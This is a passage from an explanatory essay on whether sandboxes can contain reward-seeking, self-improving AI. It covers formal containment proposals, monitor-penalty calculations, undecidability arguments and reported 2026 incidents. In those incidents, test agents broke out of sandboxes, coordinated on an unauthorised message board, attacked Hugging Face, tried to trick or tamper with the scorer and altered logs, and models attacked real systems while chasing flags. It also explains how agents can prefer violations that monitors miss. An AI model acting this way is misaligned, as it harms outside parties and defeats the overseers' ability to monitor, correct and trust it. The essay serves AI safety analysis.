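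But the agent also has to believe this. As with the magic box, its experience fits two models: the reward could be what the operator gives, or the number stored in the computer's memory. An agent that believed the reward was the stored number might trick the operator into arranging to change that number after leaving the room.

Cohen and colleagues therefore give the agent an initial bias towards models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each model starts with a weight proportional to

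β^ℓ

where ℓ is the number of memory cells it can use within an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a model that needs ten extra cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight. A model in which outside events affect the current episode's reward has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room, so it should need more memory.

The researchers prove that, if this holds for all sufficiently accurate models, the agent will probably eventually settle on models that give it no reason to influence the outside world. The probability approaches 1 as β approaches zero. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions.

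The guarantee applies only in the long run, and no real computer could run the algorithm, which has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds. The evidence for the assumption about memory is also preliminary. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) presents evidence from ten simulated environments, where agents generally used wider neural networks for larger environments. A more direct test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

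### What remains open inside the box

The operator is still inside the room, and the agent's reward depends on convincing the operator. If a wrong answer is more persuasive than a correct one, the agent has reason to give it. Cohen and colleagues do not consider such deception dangerous in itself, because people can discover the mistake and try again. They suggest asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal. In another version of the design, two agents in the room argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early.

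The agent might also threaten to cause harm outside the sandbox unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving it. This defence works if the operator recognises the threat and can avoid acting on anything the agent has said.

A more basic gap for a self-improving system is that the proof assumes nobody has tampered with the computer running the agent. BoMAI can only print text, so it would need a software flaw or the operator's help to change its reward code during an episode. A system with permission to rewrite files might need neither. Although it could gain nothing by taking over the world after the episode, it could still benefit from editing a reward that arrives before the door opens. Developers would also need to prevent the system from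 changing its reward code while it is inside the room.

### Holding for long enough

Defenders of sandboxing can agree with Everitt and colleagues that isolation will not contain increasingly capable agents indefinitely. They claim that barriers need only hold while people build systems with better motives, perhaps with help from the systems inside. Cohen and colleagues make the related point that once an agent such as BoMAI has no goals outside the room, people can work on the remaining problems and "tinker until it works."

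For this plan to work, the barriers must hold for as long as the plan requires. If a system has a 1% chance of breaking out each month, it has about a 79% chance of staying contained for two years. Raising that to 90% would require a monthly risk below about 0.44%. These figures assume that the monthly risk stays constant. To keep it constant, developers would have to strengthen the barriers as fast as the systems became better at defeating them, or stop making the systems more capable for a while.

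People would also have to notice breaches early enough to recover from them. If a sandbox sometimes fails safely, researchers can repair it after each failure and keep using it for years, but a single unrecoverable breach would end the plan, however well the sandbox had worked until then.

The contained systems would have to produce work that people can check. A proof or a faster program may be fairly easy to verify, but a proposal for giving AI better motives could be persuasive and wrong. If people cannot tell that it is wrong, they may use it to build the next system and remove the restrictions because they trust the result.

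Finally, developers would have to accept the drawbacks of isolation for as long as it was needed, even if competitors gave their systems more freedom. They would also have to use the time to work out how to build a better-motivated system. Otherwise, even a barrier that held for ten years would be of limited help.

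## The case that a sandbox will not be enough

To do its job, a self-improving system needs code it can change and a score that depends on its work. Both give it some influence over how people judge it, and that influence matters more as the system becomes more capable. Critics of sandboxing therefore doubt that a sandbox would hold for as long as people needed it.

### Permission to edit

*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that control robots or simulated bodies, describes strict recursive self-improvement as a loop in which each improvement also improves the process that makes the next one. In such a loop, changes reach the reward code, the programs that set practice tasks, the training pipeline and the verifiers used to decide which changes to keep. Developers can make all of these read-only, but then the system can no longer improve its own improvement process.

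Defenders of sandboxing can answer that self-improvement is useful without this much freedom. Most of the work in the survey improves the agent, and few systems make a recursive update. Ganesan's research agent produced new results in quantum information even though it could not write to its scorers.

A fixed scorer becomes less useful as the system improves. If the system already solves 98 of a test's 100 tasks, its score can hardly rise any further. Somebody has to write a harder test, and the AI may soon be the best qualified to do it. Developers who need a useful score would then be under pressure to let the AI edit its scorer, even if it had no interest in tampering. People could review each new test before installing it, but the safety of the reward function would then depend on how thorough their review was.

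### The scorer has to read the work

Moving the scorer to another computer can stop an agent from changing the reward code. It cannot remove this route:

action → finished work → scorer → reward

Training requires a score that depends on the agent's work, so the agent can always influence what the scorer reads, even when the scorer is a person. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, consider the extreme case of an AI inside a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals. Complete isolation would mean giving up the AI's benefits, and they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that even a minimal channel of communication cannot fully guarantee safety.

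The agent also gets information from its score. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) points out that systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine assume they can consult the verifier's data as often as they like. When the data come from an experiment, repeatedly searching the same results produces false discoveries, which raise the score even though nobody has changed the scorer. If each useless change has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, a system that independently tests 20 of them has a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks good. With 100 changes, the chance is over 99%.

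The paper's remedy is to use each batch of data first as evidence, analysed by a method fixed in advance, and only then as a reward for new candidates. This protects the evidence, but the system needs new data for every round of improvement.

Developers can also narrow the channel, for example by accepting only formal proofs. A small program can check every step and, unless it has a bug, will reject an invalid one however persuasive the writing is. A plan for training the next model could not go through such a channel, so a person would still have to judge it.

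### A fixed barrier and a growing system

Everitt and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable agent "may find ways around most defenses", including isolation and encryption of the reward process. This is an engineering judgement that their mathematics does not prove, and it leaves open how long a good barrier might last.

A risk that looks small today can become serious if it grows with the system's abilities. Suppose a barrier has a 0.1% chance of failing each month. If that risk stays constant, the barrier has about a 95% chance of lasting four years. If the risk doubles every six months, the chance of lasting two years is still 91%, but the chance of lasting four is only 20%. Two years without a failure would therefore be weak evidence that the barrier will last another two.

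Developers can use AI to look for weaknesses in the barrier, and they have the advantage that they can inspect and repair their own software. After its agents broke out of their sandboxes in July 2026, OpenAI began investing in automated tests in which its models continually attack its isolation boundaries in simulation.

Using models to test the barrier helps most when they are at least as good at finding weaknesses as the model inside. That is hard to arrange for a company's most capable model, since every other available model is weaker. The company could use a copy of the model, but would then have to trust the copy to report what it found. The copy could omit a weakness from its report if leaving it unfixed served its goals.

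### When penalties favour hidden violations

Developers can penalise tampering that a monitor detects, but an agent may respond by choosing violations that the monitor usually misses. In the example below, the monitor catches 90% of blatant violations and 10% of subtle ones, and wrongly flags 5% of honest work. Each entry in the last three columns is the reward minus the average penalty.

| Strategy | Reward without a penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 7 |
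|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Blatant violation | 1.0 | 0.1 | −2.6 | −5.3 |
| Subtle violation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Without a penalty, the blatant violation pays best. A penalty of 1 makes the subtle one best, and so does a penalty of 4. Honest work comes out ahead of a violation only if

penalty > (reward for the violation − reward for honest work) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

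For the subtle violation, this is 0.3/0.05, or 6. Shen's simpler condition for a sufficient penalty had no denominator because it assumed that the software recorded every violation and never flagged honest work. If the monitor flags a subtle violation no more often than it flags honest work, no penalty is large enough.

The calculation applies to an agent that compares all three strategies, but training can go wrong in a simpler way. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) shows this with Qwen3-4B, the small model that learned to overwrite its scorer in earlier experiments. The researchers varied the size and frequency of the penalties, and measured their size relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 training steps, before the model began to hack. Larger penalties suppressed hacking better. Small, infrequent penalties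 did not reduce it, and the model learned the hack without first learning to evade the monitor.

A weak penalty for detected tampering may be too small to matter, while a strong one may teach the agent to evade the monitor, as it did in REALab. Developers could avoid this dilemma by keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the reward and using them only to alert people. Training then wouldn't directly favour evasion, though an agent that knows about the monitor might still plan around it.

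### A proof that containment is undecidable

In a 2021 journal article, Alfonseca and colleagues argue that strict containment is impossible in principle. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy must predict harm perfectly, and they prove that no method can do this.

1. Suppose a checker could take any program and any input, and always correctly answer whether running the program would harm people.
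2. Choose any program T and input I. Write a new program that runs T on I, which by itself harms nobody, and then does something harmful if T ever finishes.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T finishes, so the checker's answer also reveals whether T finishes.
4. The mathematician Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine this for every program and input. The perfect checker therefore cannot exist.

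The same proof works for reward tampering. If the new program overwrites its reward function when T finishes, a checker that could detect all future tampering would again solve the halting problem. Developers of a self-improving system therefore cannot have a procedure that correctly predicts, for every possible successor, whether it will tamper.

But people building a sandbox don't need to sort every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to the search for "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify them. In 2016, about 40 programs of the size called "five-state" were still unresolved, and the best one found at that size ran for 47,176,870 steps. An online collaboration settled the rest in 2024. People can sometimes solve the cases they care about even when a problem has no general solution.

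A checker can also leave some cases undecided. If it approves only the programs it can prove safe, it will never approve a dangerous one, as long as its definition of safety is right. But the theorem shows that it will unavoidably reject some harmless programs too. The Gödel machine has the same limitation because it also requires proof.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence could not be restricted in this way because it would need a general programming language and would take the state of the world as its input. This is a serious obstacle to verifying the AI, but much less of one to verifying a small program that guards its reward file. Engineers might prove, without predicting what the AI will do, that no request from the sandbox can change the file. That proof would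 cover only the guard, not whether the hardware was sound or the scorer gave appropriate marks.

People also run billions of programs every day without a guarantee that they are safe. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this, and say only that it isn't obvious whether the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but the answer depends on what a superintelligence could do and how well people could protect their systems, which the theorem does not address.

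### What OpenAI's agents wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent attacks software to obtain a secret text called a flag. Agents that were supposed to work separately exploited flaws in shared infrastructure to communicate, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of an internal research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

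Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, because they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. METR and Redwood found that the reason agents gave most often for joining the attack was that they wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it.

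The scorer the agents expected did not exist. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own version of the scorer checked only the flag, which most of the agents already had. The attack did not improve their test results.

*Deviant Machines* (2026) compares METR and Redwood's account with Hugging Face's forensic investigation, which concluded that an agent appeared to be looking for reference solutions on the company's servers. The two explanations are compatible because METR and Redwood found that some agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, while others were looking for computing resources or passwords. But METR and Redwood could read the agents' reasoning, so their account of the most common motive is probably better.

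The agents were cheating on a test, and none rewrote its own reward function. Some did try to interfere with the scorer and with the records of their actions. They changed some logs. They also falsified the displayed results of some commands, in what appeared to be trial attempts that were easy to notice. METR and Redwood did not see them alter the original records used to produce the investigators' transcripts.

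The incident is therefore better evidence for premise 5, that barriers fail, than for premise 3, that an agent acts for the sake of future reward. Much of the agents' reasoning was about the scorer's verdict, as you would expect from reward seekers. But some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no obvious reason to do this, unless it had decided its task was hopeless. OpenAI also found agents that had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were gaining access and collecting information for the group.

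The incident also weakens an assumption behind the calculations of when tampering is worthwhile. The break-even example assumed that the agent knew what it would gain, but the agents in the incident were wrong about this, and their mistake made them persist. A sandbox may therefore have to withstand attacks that would bring the attacker no reward.

### Impossible tasks and lessons from training

ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents could not have earned a flag by honestly reporting that a task seemed impossible. They were also allowed an unusually large amount of reasoning, and OpenAI found that some pursued riskier strategies as they used more of it.

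Training had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI examined a training run that contributed to the main model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and scoring code, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools. The training had then reinforced this behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package used a flaw in the testing interface to copy the original, and received a high reward.

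Isolation during training prevents bad habits from forming only if probing the barrier never leads to reward. If a sandbox occasionally leaks and the model gets reward through the leak, training reinforces the search for leaks, and the model may keep searching in a better sandbox.

Some agents recognised the attack as unethical and refused to take part, and others objected to particular tactics. But one agent that had paused over an unauthorised action went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. With hundreds of agents sharing what they found, the refusals did not prevent the attack.

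### The missing safeguards

OpenAI replied that the tests had run without many of the protections it uses in its products. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that running the model with ChatGPT's system prompt (standing instructions) and harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold.

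This is a large effect, and it counts against treating the incident as a forecast of what ordinary users will see. It is weaker evidence that a sandbox is enough, because the instructions and harness changed the model's behavior, while the sandbox failed. A hundredfold reduction would also leave about seven of the 700 agents, if the result carried over directly. It might not, because agents in the incident influenced one another. A few might still have found the openings, but hundreds of others would not have been there to exploit them.

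Developers also have a reason to leave such safeguards out of tests, because they want to see what the underlying model can do. The sandbox then has to provide most of the protection when people know least about the model. A similar problem would arise while training a self-improving system if its developers added safeguards only to the finished product.

Monitoring might have limited the damage. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but it was not monitoring these tests that way at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access,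 but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

OpenAI now requires staff to monitor the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the activity. The company is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. These measures address detection and the models' motives as well as the strength of the sandbox.

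Outsiders can check only part of OpenAI's explanation. The METR and Redwood inquiry covered almost exclusively July 7 to 13, and its terms excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the compromise extended and how OpenAI plans to prevent a repetition. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, which is good evidence about motive, but they did not verify the hundredfold figure or the account of training. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also did not disclose the prompt it gave the agents. The wording could matter a good deal, because Ozer and Nti found that a clear instruction can sharply reduce cheating.

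### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's models also attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, but their test environments were already connected to the internet, so they had no barrier to break through. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. While looking for the flags they had been asked to find, they broke into real companies' systems.

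At first, Anthropic saw this more as an operational failure than as a problem with the models' motives. In September, after finding a fourth incident and studying the first three in more depth, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless in pursuit of their tasks. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. When researchers reran parts of that episode with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

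Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the assigned task. The models tried to get the flag by almost any means, but did not target the scorer as OpenAI's agents did. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about reward tampering but more about the reliability of sandboxes, because a barrier that everybody believed was in place was missing.

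Anthropic thinks the attacks would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This supports sandboxing, and checking the internet connection before each test would have been easy. But the earliest incident dates from January, and Anthropic did not discover it until August, after its first search of about 141,000 test runs had missed it. A wider search of some 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Estimates of how often a barrier fails have to include the chance that someone set it up wrongly and the mistake went unnoticed for months.

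Monitors might compensate for such a mistake, but they can also miss attacks. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour in tests. However, a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitor also treated the situation as simulated.

Some tests cannot rely on isolation, because a fully isolated test cannot show how a model behaves on the real internet. Testers have to give the model access and depend on its own restraint and on people who are ready to stop it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.
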